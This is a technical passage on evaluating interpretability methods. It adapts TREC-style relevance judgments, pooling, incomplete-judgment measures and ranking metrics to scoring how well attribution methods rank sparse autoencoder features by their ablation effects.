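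The main reason to use language models for relevance judgments is their lower cost. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, writes that a typical TREC task takes about six contractors two to four weeks, plus the work of training them and writing the software. Soboroff nevertheless opposes replacing the contractors with language models. One problem is that a model's own ranking would score perfectly against its own judgments, and a better ranking would lose points wherever it differed from them.

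Parry and colleagues' results add to the doubt. Some of the search engines they tested use a language model to rank documents by relevance, which is close to the assessor's task. These engines, and smaller ones trained to imitate them, moved the most when human judgments changed. Those based on GPT-4o fell significantly when they reordered the results of a simple keyword search. This suggests that the engines had matched the original assessors' view of relevance better than other people's, although Parry and colleagues think GPT-4o most likely fell because it is sensitive to the order in which it receives the documents.

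Der and colleagues ran the largest evaluation of this kind for features. Their turn-averaged SAE is trained on the average of the model's vectors over a conversation turn, so it describes the turn with a single set of features. They compared it with a per-token SAE and a nested SAE that learns both kinds of feature. For these two SAEs, they combined each feature's activations over the turn by either sum or maximum. With the turn-averaged SAE's list, this made five lists of features per turn.

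The evaluation covered 2,000 of the assistant's turns. Claude wrote descriptions of the features from their most activating texts, and a summary of each turn with 24 entries on matters such as topic, tone and intent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then ranked the five lists by how completely they covered the summary:

| List of features | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 2.03 |
| Per-token, summed | 2.36 |
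| Per-token, maximum | 2.47 |
| Nested, summed | 3.36 |
| Nested, maximum | 4.79 |

The turn-averaged list came first for 44% of the turns, but the result reversed when Sonnet had to pick which of ten candidate turns a list described. Sonnet was right 95.0% of the time with the per-token maximum list and 73.9% with the turn-averaged one. Distinctive words identify a text better than broad features do, even though broad features cover more of what it is about.

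The judge's preferences also depended on how it was prompted. In head-to-head comparisons, Sonnet preferred the turn-averaged list 83.1% of the time, but only 49.1% when Der and colleagues supplied the opening of its reply, a common way to control the format. Doing the same with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the figure from 62.7% to 82.7%.

These results don't show that the listed features caused the response. The lists contain the most active features, and nobody removed any of them to see whether the response changed. The model also computes its features at a given word after it has chosen that word, so a feature for an enthusiastic tone could cover the summary well by detecting enthusiasm that other features had produced. Der and colleagues ran interventions, but only to test the links between features in attribution graphs, not the five lists. Language models also supplied the descriptions,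 summaries and verdicts, so a shared mistake could affect every stage. The study is good evidence that turn-averaged features summarise a response well, which is what it was designed to test.

A feature can represent a concept well but have a weak effect on the model's output. In *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026), AI agents searched a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represented each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text. Experts had chosen a reference feature for each concept. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 on how well its features separated texts about the concept from similar texts, close to the reference features' 98.92. But the best agent scored only 31.47, against the reference features' 57.75, on how much the concept appeared in the model's writing when the feature was amplified. The benchmark resembles a test collection because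 it has fixed tasks and reference answers, but its queries are concepts, so it can't measure which features explain a particular output.

### How much assessors disagree

The obvious objection to any test collection is that another judge would have decided differently. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether this matters. For each topic from the fourth TREC, two more assessors judged a sample of up to 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant documents that the topic's author had already judged.

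The usual measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. If two assessors each pick 100 documents and have 60 in common, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. The original assessor's overlap with the two others was 0.42 and 0.49. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) argues that these figures are too high, because the sample contained a much larger share of the relevant documents than of the irrelevant ones. It estimates overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35 for all the documents judged.

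Voorhees then put together many alternative sets of judgments by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic, and ordered the search engines by their average performance under each set. To compare two orders, she used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical orders have a τ of 1, and reversed orders have a τ of −1. NIST's *Consistency* gives an average τ of 0.938 between orders. For the 33 engines that searched the full collection, that means about 16 of the 528 pairs of engines swapped order. The order changed this little even though the assessors had disagreed about more than half of the documents that any of them called relevant.

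Parry and colleagues repeated the test with eight retrieval researchers, 43 queries and modern search engines, and found an average τ of 0.897. They list 0.890 for the earlier study, which is lower than NIST's figure, possibly because the study also covered a second TREC collection. Voorhees has suggested that two orders are effectively the same at a τ of 0.9, so the modern result is borderline.

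One explanation for the stability is that assessors disagree mostly about low-ranked documents, which have little influence on an engine's score. Lesk and Salton found this pattern of disagreement in a 1968 experiment, according to Sanderson. Averaging over topics also helps if an assessor's odd decisions favour different engines on different topics.

The ranking of search engines does not always stay stable when the judges change. Sanderson describes a study in which judges with expert knowledge of the subject and the documents ranked the engines differently from judges without it. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites simulations by Carterette and Soboroff in which strict assessors left the ranking stable, but liberal ones, who accept too many documents, disrupted it. If features behave similarly, setting the threshold for counting a feature as explanatory too high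 does less harm than setting it too low.

### The matching test for features

The equivalent question for features is whether the order of scoring methods survives a change in the type of ablation. No published study appears to have tested this, so what follows is a proposal:

1. fix the dictionary, a set of prompts, and an output score for each prompt;
2. judge the features under zero ablation, under resampling and, where contrasting prompts exist, under patching;
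3. order the scoring methods by their average performance under each set of judgments;
4. compute τ between the orders, and note which methods changed places and how close their scores were.

Voorhees mixed assessors from topic to topic, but it would be better to use each type of ablation for every prompt. Results from two types of ablation can differ in the same direction on prompt after prompt. Mean ablation, for instance, repeatedly undervalues saturated features like C. Mixing the types across prompts would average this bias away and make the order look more stable than it is.

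This is also why the stability of search engine rankings may not carry over. Averaging over prompts can cancel the quirks of individual assessors, but not a bias that is the same on every prompt. A gradient score with zero as its replacement value has a built-in advantage when zero ablation supplies the judgments, just as the methods that Miller and colleagues retested did better once the reference matched them.

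The invented example suggests what to expect. Each cell below counts the relevant features among a method's top three, with the two gradient methods ranked by absolute size:

| Judgments | Relevant features | Activation (B, C, D) | Gradient attribution (D, A, F) | Integrated gradients (C, D, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A, C, F | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values | A, C, D, E, F | 2 | 3 | 3 |
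| Mean ablation for A and C, zero for the rest | A, F | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Activation comes last in every row, while the two gradient methods tie in two rows and differ in the third. Real comparisons may well follow this pattern. Activation has done poorly so far under several kinds of intervention, so it will probably also do poorly under other ways of judging relevance. Differences between gradient methods are smaller and more likely to depend on the ablation. Five methods give only ten pairs, so swapping two adjacent methods lowers τ from 1 to 0.8. A useful test would therefore need many methods or variants of them.

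The same data would show how high a score a method can reasonably reach. Parry and colleagues treated their new assessors' judgments as a search engine's ranking and scored it against the original judgments. The best version scored 0.81 out of 1, and the leading engines already reach 0.78 to 0.80, so an engine that scored much higher would probably have fitted the original assessors' tastes. A researcher could similarly rank features by the effects of one type of ablation and score that ranking against judgments based on another type. A gradient method that scored above this level would probably have fitted the peculiarities of one type of ablation.

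## Pooled assessment: choosing which features to ablate

Testing every active feature can take too many ablations. Search engine evaluators had a similar problem once their collections grew, because nobody could read half a million documents for each of 50 topics. TREC's assessors read only the documents that at least one search engine had ranked highly.

### How pooling works

This method is called pooling. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, credit it to a 1975 British Library report by Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen. Applied to features, it would work as follows:

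1. rank the active features with several scoring methods;
2. take the top k features from each ranking, where k is the pool depth;
3. merge the lists and delete duplicates, which leaves the pool;
4. ablate each feature in the pool and judge its relevance from the measured effect;
5. treat all other features as not relevant.

Step 5 is safe only if nearly every relevant feature ranks highly in at least one list. With the earlier threshold of 1, the relevant features in the invented example are A, C and F. Pooling the rankings by activation and by the absolute size of gradient attribution gives:

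| Depth | From activation | From attribution | Pool | Relevant features missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B, C | D, A | A, B, C, D | F |
| 3 | B, C, D | D, A, F | A, B, C, D, F | none |

Each ranking adds features to the pool that the other ranks too low to include. At depth 2, the pool contains both C, which is fifth by attribution, and A, which is last by activation. Ranking by signed attribution would have left F out even at depth 3, because F opposes the answer.

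With full judgments, attribution has two relevant features in its top three and activation has one. The judgments from depth 2 don't include F, so it counts as irrelevant and the methods tie at one each.

### What TREC's pools missed

*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes the pools for the eighth TREC, in 1999. The collection had about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, and 41 research groups submitted 129 sets of rankings. For each topic, TREC pooled the top 100 documents from 71 of those sets. Assessors judged 86,830 documents in all. The average was about 1,737 per topic, or 0.3% of the collection. If the rankings had never overlapped, assessors would have had to judge 7,100 documents per topic.

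In 1998, Justin Zobel tested how much the pools of earlier TRECs had missed. Buckley and colleagues report that he found many relevant documents never entered the pools, especially for topics with many relevant documents. According to TREC's summary of the study, the gaps affected different search engines about equally but varied greatly between topics. Equal gaps do little harm to a comparison of engines, because the ranking stays much the same, but they matter more to someone who wants a complete list of the features behind one output.

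Zobel also tested whether pools are unfair to engines that didn't contribute to them. For each contributor, he deleted the relevant documents that it alone had added to the pool, then scored it again. A small change in score suggests that an outside engine would get a fair score. The average change was 2.2% for the third TREC and 0.5% for the fifth. He found that a pool depth of 10 substantially reduced the quality of the judgments, but a depth of 50 did not.

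Voorhees and colleagues ran a more direct test on the eighth TREC's collection. They took the top 50 documents from three neural search engines, two keyword engines and 52 old rankings that had never contributed to the pool. Assessors judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant. Adding these judgments hardly changed the order of the engines (τ was 0.993). This is good evidence that a deep and varied pool can remain useful for decades. However, the five new engines ranked between 50th and 96th out of 134, so the test did not include a new method that was much better than the old ones.

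Pooling worked less well on a collection of about a million news articles that TREC used in 2005. The pool included only the top 55 documents from each ranking. Most engines searched for the words in a topic's title, and enough articles contained those words to fill the pool. One engine instead built its queries from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. It performed only slightly above the median overall, but it alone supplied about 405 relevant documents. If it had not contributed to the pool, its score would have been 23% lower.

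Buckley and colleagues conclude that the 2005 judgments favour documents containing title words. They suspect the same bias in two collections of 25 million web pages, although a test like Zobel's gave an average change of only 3.9% for one collection. Nearly all the engines in those pools searched for title words, so removing any one engine made little difference. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues call pooling inherently biased against engines outside the pool.

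### Building a varied pool of features

A pool made up only of gradient methods could have the same weakness. Plain attribution, RelP and integrated gradients are related, so they may miss some of the same features even though they handle saturation differently. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) notes that earlier research on whether test collections are reusable had not examined pools built from a single type of engine.

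Including a method that uses no gradients would help. Kramár and colleagues tested one that divides components into blocks, patches each block as a whole, and then examines the members of the blocks with the largest effects. In the example, the blocks {A, B}, {C, D} and {E, F} have ablation effects of 2.60, 4.13 and −1.50, so three forward passes are enough to show that E or F matters. The method can fail if the effects of two features in the same block cancel each other.

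A researcher could also add features whose descriptions seem relevant. In the eighth TREC, most of the relevant documents that only one group found came from rankings that involved human intervention. Descriptions are a poor basis for judging whether a feature caused an output, but using them to choose candidates carries little risk, because a wrong guess adds only one ablation.

Some features could crowd others out of the pool, as the title-word documents did. Features that respond to the start-of-text marker, as on one of Templeton and colleagues' prompts, could take up several places, and a single feature active at 20 tokens could take up 20 places. A researcher could prevent both problems by excluding the marker and counting each feature once, provided that they also ablate each feature at all its tokens together.

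The right depth may differ between prompts, because an output that depends on many features would need a deeper pool than one that depends on a few. For search queries, *Query-specific Variable Depth Pooling via Query Performance Prediction* (2023) proposes predicting how many documents are relevant to each query and using a deeper pool when that number is higher. It reports that this method reflects the relative performance of search engines well with far fewer judgments.

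Another option is to use earlier judgments to choose what to judge next. In move-to-front pooling, assessors keep taking documents from an engine as long as it supplies relevant ones, and lower its priority when it supplies an irrelevant one. Buckley and colleagues calculate that this would have found 79% of the relevant documents in the official pool and only 48% of the irrelevant ones, using as many judgments as a pool of depth 50. A TREC slide on incomplete judgments cites the need for unbiased judgments as a reason against newer pooling schemes. For features, the approach makes sense for explaining one output quickly. It is riskier for comparing scoring methods, because methods that do well early have more influence on which features are ablated.

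### Allowing for missing judgments

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, propose a measure called bpref that ignores unjudged items instead of counting them as irrelevant:

bpref = (1/R) Σ (1 − nᵣ/R)

Here R is the number of items judged relevant, and the sum runs over those items. For each relevant item r, nᵣ is the number of items judged irrelevant that rank above it, counting only the first R irrelevant items in the ranking.

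With the depth-2 judgments from the example, A and C are relevant, B and D are irrelevant, and E and F are unjudged. Activation and attribution both have a bpref of 0.25. With all six features judged, activation scores 0.22 and attribution 0.56. Attribution's ranking of F in third place therefore has no effect on its bpref while F is unjudged.

Buckley and Voorhees tested the measure by deleting judgments at random from three TREC collections. They used a variant, bpref-10, that counts the first R + 10 irrelevant items and divides by R + 10, because the basic formula is too coarse when only one or two items are relevant. The τ between the new and original rankings of search engines stayed above 0.9 until about half the judgments were gone in the noisiest collection, and until about three quarters were gone in the eighth TREC's collection.

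Deleting judgments at random is an easier test than real pooling, where the missing judgments are for documents that every contributor ranked low. Buckley and Voorhees acknowledge that a good engine of a new kind might retrieve unjudged documents for different reasons, and call for more research before anyone relies on bpref to evaluate such engines.

Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, instead estimate the score that a ranking would get with the full set of judgments. Their target is average precision, which takes the share of relevant items at or above the rank of each relevant item and averages those shares. They describe it as the expected result of a random experiment:

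1. pick a relevant item at random and note its rank, k;
2. pick a rank at random from 1 to k;
3. record 1 if the item at that rank is relevant and 0 if it isn't.

An item missing from the ranking contributes zero. Otherwise, the second draw has a 1/k chance of landing on the relevant item itself. If it lands higher up, a random sample of judgments gives an estimate of the chance that it lands on another relevant item. The estimate for rank k is

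1/k + (p/k) × r/(r + n)

where p is the number of pool items above rank k, and r and n are the numbers of relevant and irrelevant items in the sample from that part of the ranking. (A small constant added to r and n prevents division by zero.) Suppose a relevant feature is tenth, six of the nine features above it are in the pool, and a researcher has ablated three of those and found two relevant. The estimate is 0.1 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.5. Averaging such estimates over the relevant features in the sample gives the inferred average precision.

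With 10% of the eighth TREC's judgments, the typical error in the average score was 0.027 for inferred average precision and 0.148 for bpref-10. The two measures ranked the search engines about equally well, with τ values of 0.885 and 0.876. Inferred average precision is therefore most useful when the size of a score matters as well as the order of the methods.

Neither measure can correct for relevant features that no contributor ranked highly. To estimate how many there are, a researcher has to ablate a random sample of features from outside the pool. If the sample contains relevant features, the pool is too shallow or its contributors are too similar. When gaps are unavoidable, a score that depends mainly on the top of each ranking is safer. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics* finds that on most established test collections, such scores rank search engines more stably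 than scores based on finding every relevant document.

### The cost for one prompt

Consider again the 20-token prompt with 2,560 activations in one layer, and treat each activation as a separate item. Suppose a researcher pools the top 50 from four rankings: activation times decoder norm, plain attribution, RelP and ten-point integrated gradients. If overlap reduces the 200 entries to 140 items and the researcher adds 100 at random from the other 2,420, the costs in forward passes are:

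| Task | One ablation per item | 20 resampling draws per item |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the rankings | 36 | 36 |
| Ablating the pool | 140 | 2,800 |
| Ablating the random sample | 100 | 2,000 |
| Total | 276 | 4,836 |
| Ablating everything instead | 2,560 | 51,200 |

Pooling therefore takes about a tenth of the computation. The pool also covers 5% of the activations, compared with the 0.3% of documents that TREC judged.

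The random sample can detect a badly incomplete pool but can't show that a pool is complete. If one of the 100 items is relevant, the best estimate is that about 24 relevant items lie outside the pool. Even if none of the 100 is relevant, as many as 70 relevant items could lie outside the pool, at the 95% confidence level.

For a prompt this short, pooling may not be worth the effort. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, one at a time. Patching them all took an average of 53 to 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task, or about 4 to 9 milliseconds per neuron. At that speed, 2,560 single ablations would take only 10 to 22 seconds.

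The total time rises quickly with the length of the prompt, because there are more activations to remove and each pass takes longer. If both grow in proportion to length, the 351-token outline would take about 300 times as long, or roughly 50 minutes to two hours for one layer. Pooling is more useful for long prompts like this one, and for test collections with many prompts, several layers and repeated resampling.

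### How many exact checks a cheap ranking needs

Interpretability researchers already use estimates that take little compute to decide which components to measure exactly. Kramár and colleagues patch components one at a time in order of estimated size until they have measured the K components with the largest true effects. To compare methods, they add the compute for each method's estimates to the number of patches it needs, which would be K if the ranking were perfect.

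For the example, leaving out the compute for the estimates, the number of ablations needed is:

| Order of ablation | To find C | To find C and A | To find C, A and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| True size of effect | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attribution, by absolute size | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Activation | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Attribution and activation in turn | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Alternating between the two lists when choosing features does slightly better than using attribution alone, because C ranks higher by activation than by attribution. This measure heavily penalises a method for ranking one important component low.

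In Kramár and colleagues' tests on Pythia models, plain attribution found the most important components with far fewer passes than testing components in a random order, in blocks or in random subsets, and AtP\* did better still. AtP\* needed fewer passes when it had to find only 90% of the top components, so it missed only a small minority. Attribution was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments, where the intervention was much less precise than on their designed prompts. They tested neurons and parts of attention heads, so the number of passes needed could differ for SAE features.

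Calculating this cost requires knowing the true top components, so it can't tell a researcher when to stop on a new prompt. For that, Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical check:

1. measure the components with the highest estimates;
2. patch many random subsets of the remaining components, each subset in a single forward pass;
3. for each remaining component, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't;
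4. find the smallest effect size that a t-test can rule out for every remaining component.

If the smallest size is 0.3, for example, the researcher can be reasonably confident that no unmeasured component has an effect above 0.3. Each pass gives information about all the remaining components, whereas ablating one randomly chosen feature gives information only about that feature. But the check assumes that effects roughly add up, so interactions between features can make its results misleading. Sampling single features doesn't require that assumption, so the two checks are useful together.

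### Guided-AP

Zhang and colleagues use exact measurements to correct the estimates they don't check as well as to replace those they do. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the fact that attribution's errors on one prompt often have the same sign. For each layer it makes 256 exact measurements:

1. rank the neurons by the absolute size of their attribution and divide the ranking into eight equal groups;
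2. measure eight random neurons from each group, 64 in total, and find the median error of their attributions;
3. measure the 192 other neurons with the largest attributions;
4. add the median error to the attribution of every neuron that remains unmeasured.

They compared this with using the same running time to take exact measurements only for the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error over all neurons in a layer by 17% for indirect objects, 20% for subject–verb agreement and 26% for factual completion. On two larger Qwen models, it reduced the error by 11 to 24%.

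In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest attributions instead of from randomly chosen ones. The correction then made the estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled the error for two of the three tasks on Gemma. Errors on the highest-ranked neurons predicted errors on the rest poorly, which is also a good reason to sample features from outside a pool.

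Guided-AP's lower error did little to improve the top of the ranking. Both Guided-AP and the simpler method had nearly perfect recall of the ten neurons with the largest true effects. Guided-AP also adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, so it can't change their order by signed effect. It is therefore more useful for estimating the size of many effects than for finding the few features that best explain an output.

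Zhang and colleagues also tested whether errors recur across prompts, this time for attention heads. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and averaged the error for each measured head. They then used these averages to correct the heads' average attributions over 100 other prompts. For factual completion, the correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B.

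The correction did not help on every task, and on indirect objects it increased the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because they chose which heads to measure by attribution size, so the measured errors were not representative. They found no clear improvement in top-ten recall for average effects. In a related test, they used curvature estimates from earlier prompts, instead of measured errors, to choose which heads to check on new prompts. One setting reduced the average error by 11% but lowered top-ten recall from 99.2% to 97.0%.

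These results cover neurons and attention heads, and Zhang and colleagues leave sparse features to later work. The correction may help less with SAE features if their attributions are already accurate, as Zhang and Wang found they were for patching in GPT-2 small. It could help more with zero ablation, where attribution tends to make larger errors.

### A proposed protocol for features

No published study appears to have used pooled assessment to compare rankings of SAE features, so the following protocol is a proposal. The depth of 50 and the sample of 100 are starting points that would need testing.

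1. Choose the dictionary, the prompts and an output score for each prompt. Fix the type of ablation, the treatment of the error term and the threshold for relevance before looking at any results.
2. On a few short prompts, ablate every active feature. Use these prompts to find out how deep the pool must be to include nearly all the relevant features.
3. On each remaining prompt, rank the active features by absolute size with several different kinds of method, including at least one that uses no gradients. Count each feature once, however many tokens it is active on.
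4. Merge the top 50 from each ranking, and add any features that a researcher suspects from their descriptions.
5. Draw 100 more features at random from those outside the pool, taking equal numbers from high, middle and low attributions. Record each feature's chance of selection, so that later estimates can give it the right weight.
6. Ablate all the selected features at every token where they are active. Save the signed effects as well as the relevance judgments, so that other researchers can apply a different threshold.
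7. Leave out each family of methods in turn, such as all the gradient methods, and delete the relevant features that only that family contributed. If its scores fall sharply, the judgments would probably be unfair to a new kind of method.
8. If that test fails, or if the random sample contains more than the occasional relevant feature, deepen the pool or add a different kind of method, then repeat steps 4 to 7.
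9. Remove the leading features in groups, because single ablations can miss redundant features even when the pool contains them.
10. When someone proposes a new scoring method, ablate any unjudged features in its top 50 before comparing it with the others, and add the results to the collection.

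## Ranking metrics: scoring a list of features against the judgments

Once a researcher has judged the features on a prompt, a metric can turn each method's ranking into a single score. The choice of metric depends on whether someone wants to read a few leading causes, find every cause, or learn how similar two lists are.

The examples below use the six invented features again. A, C and F are relevant because their absolute ablation effects are at least 1. Ranking the features by activation gives the order B, C, D, E, F, A. Ranking them by absolute gradient attribution gives D, A, F, B, C, E.

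### Counting the relevant features

The simplest metrics count relevant features down to a chosen rank k:

precision at k = relevant features in the top k / k

recall at k = relevant features in the top k / R

where R is the total number of relevant features. Precision suits a person who will read only the top five features and wants as few wasted entries as possible. Recall suits someone who wants to find every cause, for example after a model has misbehaved, when missing a cause is worse than reading a few irrelevant descriptions.

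Ranking by activation puts one relevant feature in the top three and ranking by attribution puts two, so precision at 3 is 0.33 for activation and 0.67 for attribution. Recall at 3 is the same because R is also 3. Both metrics ignore the order within the top k. Precision at 5 can't exceed 0.4 on a prompt with only two relevant features, so its average over prompts depends partly on how many relevant features each prompt has.

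The measure that Yilmaz and Aslam estimate from incomplete judgments is average precision:

average precision = (1/R) Σ (precision at the rank of each relevant feature)

Ranking by activation puts the relevant features at ranks 2, 5 and 6, so its average precision is (1/2 + 2/5 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.47. Ranking by attribution puts them at ranks 2, 3 and 5, which gives (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.59. Average precision is a good choice when the goal is to find every cause without fixing k in advance, because a relevant feature far down the list lowers the score.

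### Giving more weight to high ranks and large effects

Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, describe a family of metrics that multiply each item's gain, which depends on its relevance, by a discount, which depends on its rank, and add up the results. Precision at k belongs to this family, with a discount of 1/k down to rank k and zero below it. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) lowers the weight gradually instead:

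DCG at k = Σ gⱼ / log₂(j + 1), for ranks j = 1 to k

Here gⱼ is the gain of the feature at rank j. Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible order gives normalised DCG, or nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. nDCG suits someone who reads the top few features and cares more about large causes than small ones.

Using absolute ablation effects as gains, the ranking by activation has a DCG at 3 of 0.60 × 1 + 3.98 × 0.63 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 3.19. The best order (C, A, F) has a DCG of 5.99, so the activation ranking's nDCG is 0.53. The ranking by attribution has a DCG of 2.16 and an nDCG of 0.36.

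Rank-biased precision suits someone who reads from the top and may stop at any point:

RBP = (1 − p) Σ relⱼ pʲ⁻¹

where relⱼ is 1 if the feature at rank j is relevant and 0 otherwise. After each feature, the imagined reader goes on to the next with probability p, so a p of 0.8 corresponds to reading five features on average. Unlike recall, average precision and nDCG, this metric doesn't require R or a best possible order, which is convenient when some features are unjudged.

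| Metric | Activation | Attribution | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Rank-biased precision, p = 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| nDCG at 3, ablation effects as gains | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| nDCG at 3, Shapley values as gains | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Attribution does better on the three metrics that treat relevance as yes or no. Activation does better on nDCG because C alone accounts for two thirds of the best possible DCG, and only activation ranks it near the top. Activation's list is therefore better for seeing the largest cause early, and attribution's is better for getting as many real causes as possible into the top three.

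The scores also depend on the judgments. Using Shapley values as gains shrinks activation's lead on nDCG from 0.17 to 0.05, because D's gain rises from 0.15 to 1.575 and attribution ranks D first.

An average precision of 0.59 is lower than a random order of these six features would score on average. The random baseline is high because half of the features are relevant. If 10 of 1,000 active features were relevant, a random order would have an average precision at 3 of 0.01. An evaluation should therefore report the random baseline for its own prompts.

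Metrics also favour different methods on less artificial data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares methods for explaining predictions from tables of data, on tasks where the true importance of each column is known. Its own method has the best rank correlation with the truth on every dataset, but LIME has the best top-k precision on one task and SHAP narrowly leads on another. (LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input.)

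Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three common tests of an explanation:

- infidelity: how badly the importance scores predict the change in output when someone perturbs the inputs;
- sufficiency: how much the output score falls when only the selected inputs remain;
- comprehensiveness: how much it falls when someone deletes the selected inputs.

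They show that any two of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that users must justify their choice of test by what the explanation is for.

Researchers should fix the metric, k, the gains and the judgments before comparing methods for ranking features. Someone who tries five metrics with two sets of judgments has ten chances to find a result that favours a preferred method. Other metrics are still worth reporting, provided readers know which one the researcher chose in advance.

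### Comparing two rankings without judgments

Kendall's tau, used earlier to compare rankings of search engines, can also compare two rankings of features. It needs no judgments, so it can be used when two methods have scored the features on a long prompt that nobody has ablated. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) gives the share of pairs that two rankings order differently as (1 − τ)/2. In the example, activation and attribution disagree about the order of 9 of the 15 pairs, so τ is −0.20.

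Tau suits short lists in which every position matters, such as a ranking of scoring methods. It is less suitable for long lists of features because a swap at the bottom counts as much as a swap at the top. A ranking of 2,560 activations contains about 3.3 million pairs, and only 190 of them have both activations in the top 20.

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the formula as

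RBO = ((1 − p)/p) Σ A_d pᵈ, for depths d = 1, 2, 3, …

where A_d is the share of the top d items that the two lists have in common. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The two lists can have different lengths or contain different items, as they might if each method reported only its top 50 features.

In the example, A_d is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2, 4/5 and 1 at depths 1 to 6. If agreement stays at 1 at greater depths, RBO is 0.13 with p = 0.5 and 0.49 with p = 0.8. More than half of the 0.49 comes from depths beyond the end of the list, where complete rankings of the same features necessarily agree. The chosen p should therefore put nearly all the weight on the part of the list that someone would read.

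*MCIR* (2026) reports two measures of disagreement separately, one based on tau for the full ranking and one based on overlap between the top k items. Reporting both also makes sense for features, since two methods may agree about thousands of negligible features and disagree about the top ten.

A ranking can also become more similar to another ranking without scoring better against judgments. Singh and Anand (2016), in *Posthoc Interpretability of Learning to Rank Models using Secondary Training Data*, trained simpler models to imitate a search engine's ranking. In one setting, increasing the training data from 100 to 15,000 queries raised τ with the engine's top ten from 0.40 to 0.50, while precision and nDCG, calculated from human relevance judgments, stayed at about 0.58 and 0.34.

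### Large effects and negative effects

A few features may have far larger effects than all the others. Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on a model's verdict. On such prompts, nDCG depends mostly on where a method ranks those one or two features.

Compressing the gains reduces this dominance. These are the nDCG values at 3 for several ways of turning the absolute ablation effects into gains:

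| Gain | Activation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| log(1 + effect) | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Grade: C = 3, A and F = 2, B = 1 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Relevant or not | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The two methods change order only when the gains ignore effect size altogether. Raw effects make sense as gains if an effect of 4 is twice as important to the reader as an effect of 2. Otherwise, grades are a reasonable compromise. Precision at the same k shows whether one large effect is responsible for the result.

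nDCG divides each score by the best score possible on that prompt, so a prompt where no feature has an effect above 0.01 counts as much as one where a feature has an effect of 4. It is better to set a minimum effect in advance and leave out prompts where no feature reaches it. Those prompts have no relevant features, so recall and average precision are undefined on them anyway.

If signed effects are used as gains, features that oppose the answer have negative gains (−1.50 for F), and a list that starts with them can have a negative nDCG. Absolute effects avoid negative scores, but they give a method full credit for F even if the method treats F as support for the answer.

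One remedy is to give credit for a feature only when the method also gets its sign right. Activation can't indicate opposition, so it would lose credit for F, and its average precision would fall from 0.47 to 0.28. Attribution gives F the correct sign, so its average precision would stay at 0.59. Another remedy is to score supporting and opposing features as separate lists, which is clearer when the reader wants only the features that support the answer.

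### Inactive features and ties

Under zero ablation, features that are inactive on a prompt tie at zero in both the ranking and the causal reference, so including them can make a poor method look excellent.

A version of tau that corrects for ties appears in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023):

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. T and U are the numbers of pairs that tie in only one ranking. For the six active features alone, the τ_b between activation and absolute ablation effect is −0.07. Adding 94 inactive features raises it to 0.89, because nearly every pair of an active and an inactive feature is in the same order in both rankings. If software breaks the ties by feature number, the inactive features also appear in the same order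 in both rankings, and tau rises to almost 1.00.

Search engine evaluators have had a similar problem. Corsi and Urbano found ties in 77% of the sets of rankings submitted to TREC's web search task between 2009 and 2014. Breaking ties by document number inflated rank-biased overlap. They describe three treatments:

| Meaning of a tie | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The items really share a rank | Give them all the top rank of their group |
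| The true order is unknown, and one list is a reference | Average the score over every way of breaking the ties |
| The true order is unknown, and neither list is a reference | Correct the score for the information lost to ties |

Inactive features share a rank under zero ablation, but the simplest policy is to leave them out and rank only the active ones. Averaging ranks is more useful for active features whose effects differ by less than the measurement error, which may happen under resampling.

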